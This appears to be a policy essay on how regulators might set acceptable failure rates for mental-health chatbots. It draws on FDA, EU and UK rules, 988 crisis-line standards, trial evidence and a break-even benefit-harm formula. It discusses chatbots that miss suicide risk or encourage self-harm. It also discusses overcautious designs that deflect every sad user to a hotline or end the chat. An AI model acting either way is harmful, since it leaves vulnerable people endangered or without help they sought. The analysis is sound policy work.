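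The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee wanted trials to report false-negative rates for safety events, meaning how often such events are missed. It also wanted few exclusions, so that participants would resemble real patients. *FDA’s Digital Health Advisory Committee Considers Generative AI Therapy Chatbots for Depression* (2025), by the law firm Orrick, lists suicidal thoughts and self-injury among the events that makers should count. Testing would begin under a clinician's supervision and move towards more independent use only as the evidence allowed. The committee did not say what false-negative rate would be too high.

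Supervised testing is sensible, but it leaves *P2* unmeasured. Nicholas Jacobson, who co-developed Therabot, told the committee that staff in its randomized trial monitored every message in near real time and stepped in when necessary. A trial like that can measure how often a chatbot fails, but not how often failures lead to harm when nobody is watching, because the staff are there to prevent the harm.

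FDA then asked about selling the chatbot without a prescription. Members were more comfortable with it treating mild symptoms than moderate to severe depression. They thought over-the-counter sale would raise the risk even for people who already had a diagnosis, and raise it further if the chatbot made the diagnosis itself. They saw the most risk in a chatbot that would diagnose and treat several conditions in people who had never seen a clinician. For children and adolescents, they demanded large trials run by specialists and expressed "strong discomfort" with any use that was autonomous or without a prescription.

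The committee's order of concern fits the formula. Severe depression probably raises *P2* because the person who receives a bad reply is already closer to danger, and youth may raise it too. A supervising clinician lowers it by catching some failures before they do harm. A regulator could therefore permit a higher failure rate in a supervised product for mild depression than in an unsupervised one for suicidal teenagers, though it would have to choose both rates without measurements.

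FDA took up the same idea in an August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI devices. The paper places each function on a grid, according to *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) by the law firm Covington. One axis measures how strongly the software directs a person's actions, or whether it acts by itself, and the other measures the consequences of relying on a wrong answer. Covington notes that FDA has not said how the grid corresponds to Classes I to III or how much evidence each part would require.

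*FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies obtain clearance, reports that FDA may rate functions as more dangerous when patients use them directly, because patients can't check the answer. FDA would also test whole conversations, since a chat that begins with information can drift into advice. It would count needless escalation as a failure, so a chatbot couldn't pass by sending everyone to an emergency department. It would also expect companies to set their pass marks before testing.

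FDA also asked whether it should accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics strongly favours this, arguing that a trial captures one version of a model and that monitoring catches failures nobody predicted. The trade makes sense for a bug in a scheduling tool but less sense for suicide risk, because monitoring catches failures only after they have reached a patient. Michael Abrams of the consumer group Public Citizen had warned the committee that FDA too often approves products first and evaluates the problems later.

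FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* is not guidance, and it states that it doesn't propose any change of policy. Patients, care providers and device companies submitted hundreds of comments on it, according to *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026).

### No authorized chatbot, and one that gave up

As of November 2026, FDA had not authorized any chatbot for mental health care. Moen (2026), in *Is AI therapy FDA-approved?*, counted 1,614 AI-enabled devices on FDA's list in September 2026, none of which was a generative AI product for a mental health condition. FDA has cleared several prescription programs that are not conversational AI, including one in July 2026 for some symptoms of schizophrenia. Two companies have advertised that their mental health chatbots qualify for faster review, but GAO notes that this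 doesn't guarantee authorization.

Some AI therapy now reaches patients through a pilot programme called TEMPO. MedTech Dive reported in September 2026 that FDA lets participants collect data from real use without authorization before sale. One participant, Limbic, delivers cognitive behavioural therapy through phone calls with an AI voice. The pilot covers depression and anxiety, and its devices must be used alongside outpatient treatment supervised by a clinician. If FDA required participants to record failures and follow patients afterwards, TEMPO could produce some of the first evidence on *P2*, although only for supervised patients.

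The ordinary route can be hard enough to make a company withdraw its product, as Woebot's case shows. People wrote its chatbot's replies in advance, so it could not improvise a dangerous one. In 2021 FDA gave the company's program for postpartum depression a "breakthrough" designation, which offers closer contact with reviewers but does not permit sales. Woebot shut its app on June 30, 2025, after about 1.5 million people had used it. Its founder, Alison Darcy, told the health news site STAT that the main reason was the cost and difficulty of meeting FDA's requirements. She also said that AI was advancing faster than the agency could work out how to regulate newer models.

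The company's account of Woebot's closure is not neutral evidence, and Woebot also faced competition from chatbots that could talk about anything. But the outcome should bother supporters of the device view, because a company that sought authorization for a cautious product shut it down, while people in distress kept using general-purpose chatbots whose makers had never sought authorization.

### How the most-used chatbots escape

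Those chatbots are not regulated as medical devices because of how US law defines a device. A product is a device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent a disease, and the law excludes software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to disease. FDA also declines to enforce its rules against some low-risk devices, such as an app that offers anxious patients a coping "skill of the day." As Moen explains, FDA's general wellness policy, revised in January 2026, covers products that claim to help manage stress, but not those that claim to help treat an anxiety disorder.

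A company can therefore stay outside the system by changing how it describes its product. A chatbot that "helps you handle stress" is a wellness product, but one that "treats anxiety disorder" is a device, even if the model, its replies and its users are the same. Thomas Hull of Slingshot AI asked the committee to affirm that wellness products built on generative AI, such as his company's app Ash, can remain low-risk under existing policy. Zuckerman answered that the categories overlap and that vulnerable users may quickly move from mild problems to a crisis.

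Companion and general-purpose chatbots are even further from meeting the definition of a medical device, because their makers usually don't claim to treat anything. Sneha Dave of the patient group Generation Patient urged FDA to treat companion chatbots as medical devices because many chronically ill teenagers and young adults use them as unofficial mental health support. FDA has not regulated them so far.

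FDA may have more legal authority over chatbots than it has used. Its regulations allow it to infer a product's intended use from the product's design and distribution as well as from the company's claims. If a companion app advertised to lonely people, remembered their symptoms and led them through therapy exercises, FDA could argue that the company intended it as treatment, even if the terms of service denied this. The argument is much weaker for a general-purpose chatbot, because a company's knowledge that some users seek treatment is probably not enough to show that it intended to provide it.

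There is a good reason to tie regulation to a product's purpose. Otherwise a diary, a search engine or a novel could count as a medical device because someone turned to it in despair. But the severity and probability of harm don't depend on a company's intentions. If two chatbots fail equally often with equally vulnerable users, the device view gives no principled reason to restrict one and ignore the other.

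### Europe and Britain

The EU's AI Act closes only part of this gap. The Act classes an AI medical device as high-risk if the device needs outside assessment, which would cover a therapy chatbot in Class IIa or above. The provider must then reduce risks as far as technically feasible and judge the remaining risk acceptable. The provider must also consider effects on minors and other vulnerable groups, and test the system against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds." This comes closer to requiring a permitted failure rate than most laws do, but the provider still chooses the number.

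These duties were originally due to apply from August 2026 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act, and from August 2027 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing those dates to as late as December 2027 and August 2028, respectively.

Companion chatbots are not on the high-risk list. The legal scholar Fraser observed in 2024 that their providers essentially only had to tell users they were talking to an AI. He argued that this was too little because people who know a chatbot is an AI still respond to it as if it were human.

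One prohibition does apply to every kind of chatbot. Since February 2025, the Act has banned AI systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or social or economic situation, if this materially distorts the person's behaviour and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A companion designed to make lonely children feel guilty about leaving might well break this rule, but a chatbot that fails to detect that a user is suicidal probably would not, because that failure isn't exploitation. The ban does not set a failure rate, and it may not protect an adult whose vulnerability comes from a passing crisis.

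Britain also looks first at the purpose the maker claims. In February 2025, its medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, published guidance on when digital mental health products count as medical devices, which depends on whether they have a medical purpose and how complex their functions are. Under current rules, much therapy software falls into the lowest class, where manufacturers largely certify their own products. The government plans to move more of it into higher classes, but this would not affect a companion chatbot whose maker claims no medical purpose.

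### Safety levels for mental health AI

AI Safety Levels for Mental Health (ASL-MH) is a proposal to grade mental health AI by what it does. It borrows its name and structure from Anthropic, which ties stricter safeguards to more dangerous AI capabilities. The first of its six levels is general AI with no mental health function. The next three are tools that provide information, tools that offer supportive conversation, and systems that assist clinicians. The fifth is autonomous agents that give personal therapeutic guidance, and the sixth is experimental systems that should stay in research settings. Human oversight becomes stricter as the levels rise, and the proposal would keep supportive chatbots away from patients in acute danger.

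The levels are easier to understand than device classes, and they would cover a "wellness" chatbot that behaves like a therapist. But they don't set a limit on how many failures are permitted at each level. A company with a general-purpose chatbot could also easily avoid them if it may declare that its product has no mental health function.

Regulators could close that loophole by assigning levels based on measured use. The example service could call itself a homework helper, but with 1,500 at-risk conversations a week it would have to meet the standard for supportive conversation. A company would have to count these conversations to know its level, and regulators would have to audit the count.

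## The view that a chatbot must do at least as well as a crisis line

The device view is hard to apply because nobody knows how often a bad reply leads to a death. Comparing chatbots with people avoids this problem. If a chatbot and a crisis counsellor talk with equally vulnerable people, and a given kind of failure does the same harm in either case, then the chatbot does no more harm than the counsellor as long as it fails no more often, whatever the value of *P2*. A regulator would only have to measure the two failure rates.

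The comparison also relies on a judgment society has already made, that crisis lines are worth supporting despite their failures. Crisis counsellors get tired, misread people and occasionally say something terrible, yet governments fund the lines and advertise their phone numbers. Governments also write rules for crisis lines, and a chatbot regulator could borrow them.

The obvious American crisis line to compare chatbots with is the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline, which takes calls, texts and online chats from anyone. More than 200 independent centres respond to them. The Substance Abuse and Mental Health Services Administration (SAMHSA), a federal agency, oversees the network, and the non-profit Vibrant Emotional Health administers it.

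### What 988 requires of its centres

A new centre needs six to eight months to join the 988 Lifeline network, according to the Lifeline's *Minimum Standards for Crisis Contact Centers*. It must be accredited by an outside body, such as the American Association of Suicidology, but a centre in an area that needs one may join provisionally and obtain accreditation within a year.

SAMHSA's *Saving Lives in America* (2024), the network's quality plan, sets out the training for new counsellors. They take the Lifeline's core courses, complete at least eight live role-plays and two simulated conversations, and spend 10 to 20 hours observing an experienced colleague. Only trained, live counsellors may answer, so a chatbot could not join the network however well it performed.

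988 Lifeline's *Suicide Safety Policy* (2024) requires counsellors to ask about suicide in every conversation, even if the caller has not raised it. The accompanying guide, *Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy (2024)*, requires them to ask whether the person has had thoughts of suicide in the past few days and whether they have done anything to harm themselves today. Counsellors should ask within about five minutes, or five to seven messages. If the person confirms suicidal thoughts, the counsellor must carry out a safety assessment covering the person's desire to die, their intent, their capability and whatever holds them back. When someone is at imminent risk, the counsellor tries to secure their safety with their cooperation and sends emergency services without consent only as a last resort.

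If a caller has had suicidal thoughts within the past 24 hours, the centre must offer two follow-up conversations, the first 24 to 72 hours later, and must try at least three times to reach them. Centres may not block callers, and may limit the length of a conversation only for a clinical reason. A chatbot that posts a helpline number and closes the chat would break these rules.

Each month, centres review between 0.5% and 3% of their contacts and score them on a standard form. SAMHSA expects 90% of counsellors to score at least 70% every month, and each centre to score at least 70% overall every quarter. A centre that falls short for two quarters in a row must follow an improvement plan, and the administrator can eventually remove it from the network.

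A counsellor could presumably score above the 70% pass mark in a month that included one grave mistake, because the form covers many aspects of a conversation. SAMHSA's quality requirements set no maximum for how often counsellors may overlook a suicidal person or respond harmfully to one.

988 has a separate process for sentinel events, which it defines as unforeseen incidents involving someone who contacted the line that lead to a death, serious harm or significant media coverage. The centre must report the event within 24 hours of discovering it and normally has five business days to complete a full report. It also reviews the transcript or recording, and the administrator then looks for root causes and recommends changes. The network must investigate any such death, but SAMHSA accepts that these events can happen even when staff have followed every protocol, so a death does not prove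 that anyone was at fault.

### How many people get through

The 988 crisis line publishes how often it fails to answer. GAO's *Suicide Prevention* (2026) analysed about 19.1 million calls, texts and chats from July 2022 to September 2025.

| Contact | Share answered | Average wait, by month |
|---|---|---|
| Calls | Rose from about 83% to about 90% | 31 to 39 seconds |
| Texts | Between 82% and 100%, by month | 44 seconds to over 12 minutes |
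| Chats | Between 70% and 99%, by month | 27 seconds to over 4 minutes |

The share of calls answered varies widely by state, from about 57% to 100% in September 2025. Nationally, the line received 460,264 calls that month, and about 10% of them, or roughly 46,000, went unanswered. Some of those callers had changed their minds or lost their connection, but 10% is still twice the share of abandoned contacts that SAMHSA's targets allow a centre.

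The service stays open when a centre misses a target. The administrator must step in only after a centre answers fewer than 80% of calls for two consecutive quarters. SAMHSA also wanted local centres to answer more than 90% of their texts and chats by September 2026, but the administrator told GAO that it did not expect all of them to meet that target. The network therefore tolerates a stated failure rate, but only for answering calls.

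### What researchers heard when they listened

Mishara, Chagnon and colleagues (2007) listened in on 2,611 calls to 14 centres in the 1-800-SUICIDE network, a forerunner of 988, for *Comparing Models of Helper Behavior to Actual Practice in Telephone Crisis Intervention*, the largest American study of what happens once a counsellor answers. They found that the centres varied greatly, that counsellors did not systematically assess suicide risk, and that some calls may have saved lives.

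The detailed figures are worse than that summary suggests. *The Effectiveness of Crisis Line Services* (Hoffberg, Stearns-Yoder and Brenner, 2020) reports that counsellors did not ask 50.5% of callers about suicidal thoughts. It also reports that 15.6% of calls fell below a minimum acceptable standard, for example because the counsellor showed no empathy or respect. In four calls, the counsellor told a suicidal caller to go ahead. In two others, the research team had to start an emergency rescue because the counsellor had not.

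Counsellors could also fail to act on a danger they knew about. *Helping Callers to the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline* (2016) found that counsellors at eight centres started an emergency rescue in only 37.9% of cases in which the caller had already taken some action to end their life. Even so, *An evaluation of crisis hotline outcomes. Part 2* (Gould, Kalafat and colleagues, 2007) found that suicidality fell significantly during the call among the 1,085 suicidal callers it assessed.

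A decade later, RAND sent two raters to ten Californian hotlines, where they listened to 241 calls. *Suicide Prevention Hotlines in California* (Acosta, Whitley and colleagues, 2017) reports that counsellors asked 69% of callers about current suicidal thoughts, 25% about recent ones and only 21% about past attempts. Callers' distress fell in just under half of the calls and stayed the same in most of the others. The counsellors knew that someone might be listening, so they may have performed better than usual.

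Whether a counsellor asked about current suicidal thoughts depended heavily on which centre answered the call. Counsellors at centres belonging to the national Lifeline asked 77% of callers, compared with 52% at other centres. Ramchand, Jaycox and colleagues (2016), in *Characteristics and Proximal Outcomes of Calls Made to Suicide Crisis Hotlines*, point out that callers do not generally choose who takes their call, and urge centres to monitor calls continuously.

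Training seems to improve some skills more than others. In a randomized trial across the national network, monitors listened to 1,507 calls and compared counsellors who had taken a suicide-intervention course with those who had not. Callers were more likely to seem less suicidal and more hopeful by the end of the call if their counsellor had taken the course. But the trained counsellors were no more likely to ask about plans, intent or earlier attempts. A warm manner and a thorough risk assessment are evidently separate skills, and a chatbot might be good at only one of them.

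Callers rate crisis lines much more highly than the listeners do. Gould, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *National Suicide Prevention Lifeline (Now 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline)*, interviewed 437 adults who had been suicidal when they called one of 12 centres in 2020 and 2021. Of these, 97.7% said the call had helped, and 88.1% said it had stopped them from killing themselves. Three people (0.7%) said it had made things a little worse. Suicidal thoughts had returned in 40.8% by the time of the interview, an average of 13 days after the call.

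These interviews probably make the service look better than it is. Counsellors chose whom to invite and left out anyone who needed emergency services. People who felt badly treated may have been less willing to talk to a researcher, and those who had died could not take part. A chatbot company's survey of its satisfied users would have the same problem, and a regulator should not accept either as a measure of failures.

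A regulator who wants chatbots to match crisis lines would first have to find out how well crisis lines work. Hoffberg and colleagues reviewed 33 studies of crisis lines, only two of which were randomized trials, and judged that about 80% of the studies had a high risk of bias.

### Chatbots against counsellors

Few studies compare chatbots directly with human responders, and most of those use artificial tasks. In 2025, RAND researchers gave ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini a written test long used with counsellors that involves rating possible replies to suicidal people. Claude's ratings were closer to those of experts than the ratings of professionals tested after suicide-prevention training in earlier studies. ChatGPT did about as well as counsellors with master's degrees, and Gemini about as well as untrained school staff. All three rated the replies more favourably than the experts did.

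A model that scores well on such a test can recognize a good reply, but it may not write one after two hours of conversation with someone who keeps changing the subject. In another 2025 study, led by Stanford researchers, therapists and chatbots wrote their own replies to statements showing delusions, suicidal thoughts and other symptoms, and the therapists responded appropriately more often. Companies have since replaced the models in both studies.

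Another approach is to check a product against crisis-line guidance. *Mental health app crisis support assessment framework* scores apps out of 65 points, drawing partly on the World Health Organization's advice for crisis lines. Its criteria include how easily a user can find help, whether the app lists hotlines and emergency services, and whether the information fits the user's location and language. An app could score well on all of these and still respond badly to a suicidal user.

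In a fairer test, trained counsellors and chatbots would each text with the same actors or simulated users, and clinicians would score the transcripts on 988's own form without knowing which transcripts came from chatbots. The test should not use live crisis lines, since each simulated call could delay a real one. Counsellors already practise with role-plays and simulated conversations, so a centre could run the test during training.

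### Which counsellor?

"As well as a counsellor" could mean as well as the average counsellor, an accredited one, or one who follows the rules. The choice makes a large difference, as shown by the rates at which counsellors failed to ask about suicidal thoughts. The last column applies each rate to the example service's 78,000 at-risk conversations a year.

| Comparator | Callers not asked | Conversations a year |
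|---|---|---|
| 1-800-SUICIDE network, 2003–04 | 50.5% | About 39,000 |
| Californian centres outside the Lifeline, 2014 | 48% | About 37,000 |
| Californian centres in the Lifeline, 2014 | 23% | About 18,000 |
| 988's written policy | 0% | 0 |

These rates don't measure how often counsellors missed a caller at risk. Only about a fifth of the callers in RAND's study were thinking about suicide, and counsellors may have skipped the question when a caller was plainly in no danger. To measure missed risk, researchers would need to know which callers were suicidal, including those nobody asked. No listening study gives that rate, which is the figure most needed to hold chatbots to the standard of a crisis line.

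Outcomes on crisis lines also vary with counsellors' experience. In a study of 1,206 calls to suicide prevention centres in Quebec, callers became more suicidal during 12.2% of calls taken by counsellors with less than 140 hours of experience, compared with 5.4% of calls taken by those with more. Some callers would get worse whatever the counsellor said, so neither figure is a failure rate. But a chatbot that matched the average of the two groups would do worse than the experienced counsellors callers would hope to reach.

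The average counsellor is a poor standard. Crisis lines accept inexperienced staff because they can't recruit enough experienced ones and because novices improve with practice. Neither reason applies to a company that gives every user the same model. An experienced counsellor at an accredited centre is a better comparison, and the written policy is a reasonable target for whatever a machine can do reliably, such as remembering to ask.

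One crisis-line rule that does not transfer to chatbots is to ask everyone about suicide. 988 can do this because everyone it asks has contacted a suicide line. The example service would have to ask a million users a week to reach the 1,500 who need it, and most of the million would want help with an email or a recipe. It has to ask when signs of danger appear, so it can fail to ask because it missed the signs, which a counsellor following 988's policy would not do.

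### Unanswered calls and bad answers

A chatbot replies at once, at any hour, to everyone who writes, so its defenders can reasonably count a crisis line's unanswered calls as failures. If 10% of callers get no answer, as in September 2025, and 15.6% of answered calls fall below the minimum standard, as in 2003–04, then about 24% of callers get no acceptable help. The total is only an illustration, since the two figures come from different decades, but by this count a chatbot that answered everyone and failed 20% of them would fail a smaller share of people than the crisis line.

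This argument works only for missed risks, which leave people in roughly the same danger as before, just as unanswered calls do. Harmful responses increase the danger, and prompt replies to many other people do not offset that unless one accepts the separate argument that enough benefit can justify a known rate of harm. A regulator should therefore compare the risks a chatbot misses with the calls a crisis line leaves unanswered or mishandles, but compare the chatbot's harmful responses only with the crisis line's harmful responses.

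On that narrower comparison, the human failure rate was four calls out of 2,611, or about 1 in 650. At the same rate, the example service would encourage about 120 suicidal users a year to kill themselves. With only four cases, the true rate could easily have been a third as high or twice as high, and the calls were to a network that had not yet adopted today's standards. But this was the actual performance of a service that many people trusted, and almost nobody would permit a chatbot to fail as often.

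### The power to send help

Even if a chatbot's replies were as good as a counsellor's, a counsellor could do more. A counsellor can transfer the caller to a mobile crisis team, consult a supervisor during the call or send an ambulance, and the centre can ring back the next day.

How much this matters depends on how often conversation is enough. In a study of 491 callers whom counsellors judged to be at imminent risk, about three quarters cooperated with efforts to keep them safe. A chatbot might persuade many such people too, but some of the callers who cooperated did so by agreeing to an ambulance, which a counsellor then had to call. For the remaining quarter, counsellors turned to emergency services without the caller's agreement, which a chatbot that only talks could not do.

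A company could narrow this gap by passing users to human staff or connecting them directly to 988. Transfers to 988 would cost the company little but could overwhelm the line. In September 2025, 988 received about 157,000 calls, texts and chats a week. The example service's 1,500 at-risk conversations would add about 1% to that. A chatbot a thousand times larger would have 1.5 million, nearly ten times what the whole network received. If users accepted a transfer in even a tenth of those conversations, 988's workload would almost double, and more callers would wait or give up. A large company that relies on 988 as its safeguard should therefore help pay for it or employ its own counsellors.

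### One error, many times over

Two services with the same average failure rate can differ in how many failures occur in their worst week. Suppose 100 counsellors shared the example service's at-risk conversations equally. If one counsellor began routinely agreeing with paranoid callers, this could affect at most 780 conversations a year. If an update made the chatbot do the same, it could affect all 1,500 at-risk conversations in the first week.

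Shared errors also make trying again less useful. Someone who gets a poor counsellor can ring back and will probably reach a different one. If 15.6% of calls are substandard and each call is independent, the chance of two substandard calls in a row is about 2.4%. Someone who returns to a chatbot gets the same model with the same weaknesses, so if it misinterpreted them the first time, it may well do so again.

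The same uniformity makes errors easier to correct. A crisis network has to retrain thousands of people, and counsellors at the ten centres RAND studied were still failing to ask about suicide in almost a third of calls a decade after Mishara's team listened in. A company can correct a model for all its users at once, provided it notices the fault and the correction doesn't cause another.

This is a reason to regulate updates as well as average failure rates. If the example service gave each new version to 1% of its users first, a serious fault would affect about 15 at-risk conversations in the first week instead of 1,500. A crisis centre doesn't need such a rule because it never replaces all its staff at once.

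### What the example service would have to do

If the example service had to follow 988's rules, its reviewers would read between 33 and 195 at-risk conversations a month. That is enough to show whether the chatbot often fails to ask about safety, but it would reveal little about rare harmful responses. If one conversation in 1,000 contained a harmful response, reviewers reading 195 a month would find one about every five months. Such light review makes more sense for crisis centres, where each counsellor's mistakes affect only that counsellor's callers, so the company should read far more.

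The pass mark would also need to change, because a rule that 90% of counsellors must score at least 70% makes no sense when one model handles every conversation. A new rule could instead require the company to report separate scores for teenagers, people with signs of psychosis and very long conversations, and to pass in each category.

Follow-up would be the most expensive duty. A company with a million weekly users would need as many as 3,000 follow-up conversations a week to provide two for each at-risk conversation. At 14 minutes each, the average length of a call in RAND's study, these would take up to 700 hours of staff time. The company could probably afford this, but one with a billion weekly users would need up to 700,000 hours a week. The chatbot could send the follow-up messages itself, though New York's new limits on using children's health information may rule this out for minors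 there.

The company would also have to report each sentinel event within a day of discovering it. A 988 centre reports to an administrator that can demand the transcript, order changes and suspend the centre. Chatbot companies have no such administrator, and a report only to the company's own safety team would lack the outside scrutiny that makes 988's reviews valuable.

None of these duties sets a failure rate. For missed risks, a regulator could base the limit on how often experienced counsellors at accredited centres miss them, once somebody has measured that. For harmful responses, the rules of crisis lines are a better guide than their counsellors' record, because counsellors have sometimes done indefensible things. 988 classes serious, preventable errors that could injure or kill a caller as "never events", and a single one can put a centre on an improvement plan. Under the same rule,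 the example service would have to investigate the first case in which it encouraged a user towards suicide, without waiting to see whether there were 120 cases.

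## The view that benefits can outweigh a known rate of harm

Many people in distress never call a crisis line or see a therapist. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that 58% of people with clinical-level mental health problems seek no professional help. Only 23% of people with depression in high-income countries get minimally adequate treatment, and in poorer countries the share is 8%. Waits for mental health services average more than three months.

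For these people, comparing chatbots with counsellors may be irrelevant. A man who writes to a chatbot at three in the morning because he won't call anyone would otherwise write to no one. If the chatbot usually helps people like him a little and rarely makes things worse, a regulator who withdraws it because of its failures could cause more deaths than the failures would have.

Miers and Yeh, in *Less liability could solve the AI chatbot suicide problem*, explain why people avoid existing help. Some are ashamed, and some fear for their jobs. Pilots, for example, can lose their certification if they get treatment. Others worry that a crisis line will send the police, or feel that a passing thought doesn't justify a call. People may be franker with a chatbot because it can't judge them or feel burdened, and because chatbot companies generally don't contact the police. But Miers and Yeh accept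 that traditional care and crisis lines are essential for some people, especially those in acute crisis.

*Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (2025) argues that if the highest estimates of use are right, even a marginal effect on each person may be profound across a population. This is true of harms as well as benefits, so the argument requires a way to compare the two.

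### The break-even rule

Suppose that a good response lowers a person's chance of attempting suicide by *b*, compared with no help, and that a failure raises it by *d*. If the failure rate is *r*, the average at-risk conversation lowers the chance by (1 − *r*) × *b* and raises it by *r* × *d*. The service does net good only while the first amount is larger, which means that

*r* < *b* / (*b* + *d*)

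If *b* is 0.1 percentage points and *d* is 2 percentage points, the limit is about 4.8%. A failure then does 20 times as much harm as a good response does good, so the service needs more than 20 good responses for every failure. These inputs are invented, and the limit changes greatly with them.

| Benefit of a good response (*b*) | Harm of a failure (*d*) | Break-even failure rate |
|---|---|---|
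| 0.1 points | 0.5 points | 16.7% |
| 0.1 points | 2 points | 4.8% |
| 0.1 points | 10 points | 1.0% |
| 0.01 points | 2 points | 0.5% |
| 0 | 2 points | 0% |

With the inputs in the second row and a failure rate of 1%, the example service would prevent about 77 suicide attempts a year and cause about 16. If a regulator shut it down for exceeding a limit of 0.1%, and its users then got no help, there would be roughly 60 more attempts a year.

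The break-even rate depends on that condition. Suppose a conversation with a crisis counsellor would lower the risk by 0.2 points, and a quarter of the chatbot's users would have had one without the chatbot. The break-even rate then falls from 4.8% to 2.4%. If half would have had one, it falls to zero, because even a chatbot that never fails would take away as much help as it gives. RAND found that 63% of young people who seek advice from chatbots had told nobody about it. This suggests that chatbots often aren't an addition to human help, but it doesn't show whether these young people would otherwise have talked to someone.

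The rule also allows far more missed risks than harmful responses. Someone whose danger the chatbot misses may be no worse off than without it, so *d* could be close to zero. If the chatbot missed the danger in half of all at-risk conversations, and this did no harm, it could still give harmful responses in up to 2.4% of them before doing net harm. A crisis line that missed half its suicidal callers would be a scandal, but it might still be better than no help.

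Requiring only that benefits equal harms is a low standard. A regulator can use this rule to judge when withdrawing a chatbot would do more harm than good, but the rule doesn't settle what else to require, such as the ongoing duty to reduce risk under European device law.

### How liability could make chatbots less useful

Miers and Yeh argue that lawmakers start from the premise that companies must prevent suicide. No company can, so any chatbot conversation before a suicide becomes a reason to sue. A cautious company will make its chatbot recommend the 988 crisis line at the first sign of sadness, or end the conversation. Either response can shame people, frustrate those who already know the number and teach them not to bring the subject up again, even though it may look responsible in court. Liability also discourages companies from developing better ways to detect suicidal users, because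 doing so creates legal risk. Miers and Yeh say that strict moderation of suicide-related posts on social media has similarly pushed discussion into places with less oversight.

The break-even rule shows how this could happen. Suppose a company replaces its chatbot's replies to at-risk users with a short helpline message. The failure rate falls from 1% to 0.1%, but *b* falls from 0.1 points to 0.01 because few people follow the advice. A regulator who looked only at the failure rate would call this an improvement, but with *d* still at 2 points, the example service would go from preventing about 60 attempts a year, on balance, to preventing about 6.

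Miers and Yeh suggest that legislators consider a liability shield like Section 230, the US law that protects websites from most claims over what their users post. They also want public funding for better detection of suicide risk, and they oppose clinical rules that would bring mandatory reporting to general-purpose chatbots.

But they give no data on how companies respond to liability, or on how many users stop confiding after a hotline message. A broad shield would also protect a company that knew its chatbot encouraged suicidal users and did nothing to fix it. The worry about blunt replies is mainly that companies afraid of being sued for missing a risk will treat every sad user as an emergency. A narrower shield could protect a company that tried in good faith to help but overlooked a danger, while leaving it liable for harmful responses.

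### What the trials measured

The best-known evidence of benefit is the trial of Therabot reported in *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, 2025). The researchers used online advertisements to recruit 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. They gave Therabot to 106 participants and put the other 104 on a waiting list. The app prompted its users every day for four weeks, and they could keep using it without prompts for another four.

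The researchers measured depression with the PHQ-9, a questionnaire scored from 0 to 27, on which a fall of 5 points or more counts as clinically meaningful. After four weeks, scores had fallen by 6.1 points with Therabot and by 2.6 on the waiting list, according to National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*. After eight weeks, the falls were 7.9 and 4.2. Anxiety and concerns about weight also improved more with Therabot, and these effects were large by conventional standards at four weeks.

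Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reported an average 51% fall in symptoms of depression. That figure overstates the chatbot's effect, because people on the waiting list also improved, by more than two fifths as much as chatbot users in the first four weeks. Participants also knew which group they were in, so those who got the app may have expected to feel better.

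Staff stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as expressions of suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct an inappropriate reply, such as medical advice. The safety interventions did not necessarily follow a chatbot failure. Participants sent 260 messages each on average, so there was about one correction for every 2,000 messages, or one for every eight users. Few users of ordinary chatbots have staff monitoring their conversations.

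Later trials have had mixed results. In 2025, Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues, in *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms*, assigned 995 distressed Israeli students to 12 weeks with a chatbot platform, group therapy or a waiting list. On a 21-point scale, anxiety fell by about 2.2 points more with the chatbot than in either other group. The near-identical gaps imply that group therapy reduced anxiety almost no more than the waiting list did, which makes the chatbot's advantage over human therapists less impressive. Depression fell by 2 points more with the chatbot than on the waiting list, but Psychiatric News' *Conversational AI May Help Reduce Anxiety in Young Adults* reports that the chatbot did not beat group therapy on that measure. About 35% of each group had dropped out by the three-month follow-up.

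Kuta and colleagues' own trial is more relevant to how most people use chatbots, because it included ChatGPT. They assigned 147 adults to a therapy chatbot, ChatGPT or no chatbot for three weeks. Both chatbots reduced depression on the PHQ-9 by a little under half a standard deviation compared with no chatbot, and neither worked better than the other. Neither had a clear effect on anxiety, well-being or a second measure of depression.

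The longest trial, reported in *AI Chatbots Fail to Lower Maternal Mental Distress* (Yesil, 2026), found no benefit. Researchers gave 400 pregnant women and new mothers from ethnic minorities either a maternal health chatbot or monthly children's books. After 12 months, the two groups had nearly the same levels of depression and anxiety. Women who used the chatbot more were more anxious, though this may be because anxious women turned to it more often.

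Pooling the trials gives a small effect. *Generative AI Fails to Prove Standalone Therapy Value* (Yesil, 2026) describes a meta-analysis of 20 randomized trials of generative chatbots. Depression fell by about a fifth of a standard deviation, but a more cautious calculation showed that the effect could be zero, and the effect on anxiety was not statistically significant. Fourteen of the trials had a high risk of bias, and few reported much about safety. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots* (Yuan, Dong and colleagues, 2026) found twice as large an effect on depression across ten trials, but eight of the ten used chatbots that choose from prepared replies, which are safer and less flexible than the chatbots most people now use.

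### From feeling better to staying alive

None of these results is an estimate of *b*, because none of the trials was designed to count suicide attempts. Only one of the nine PHQ-9 questions is about thoughts of death or self-harm, so a score can fall because someone sleeps and eats better. Relieving depression probably prevents some attempts, but nobody knows how many a drop of two or three points prevents.

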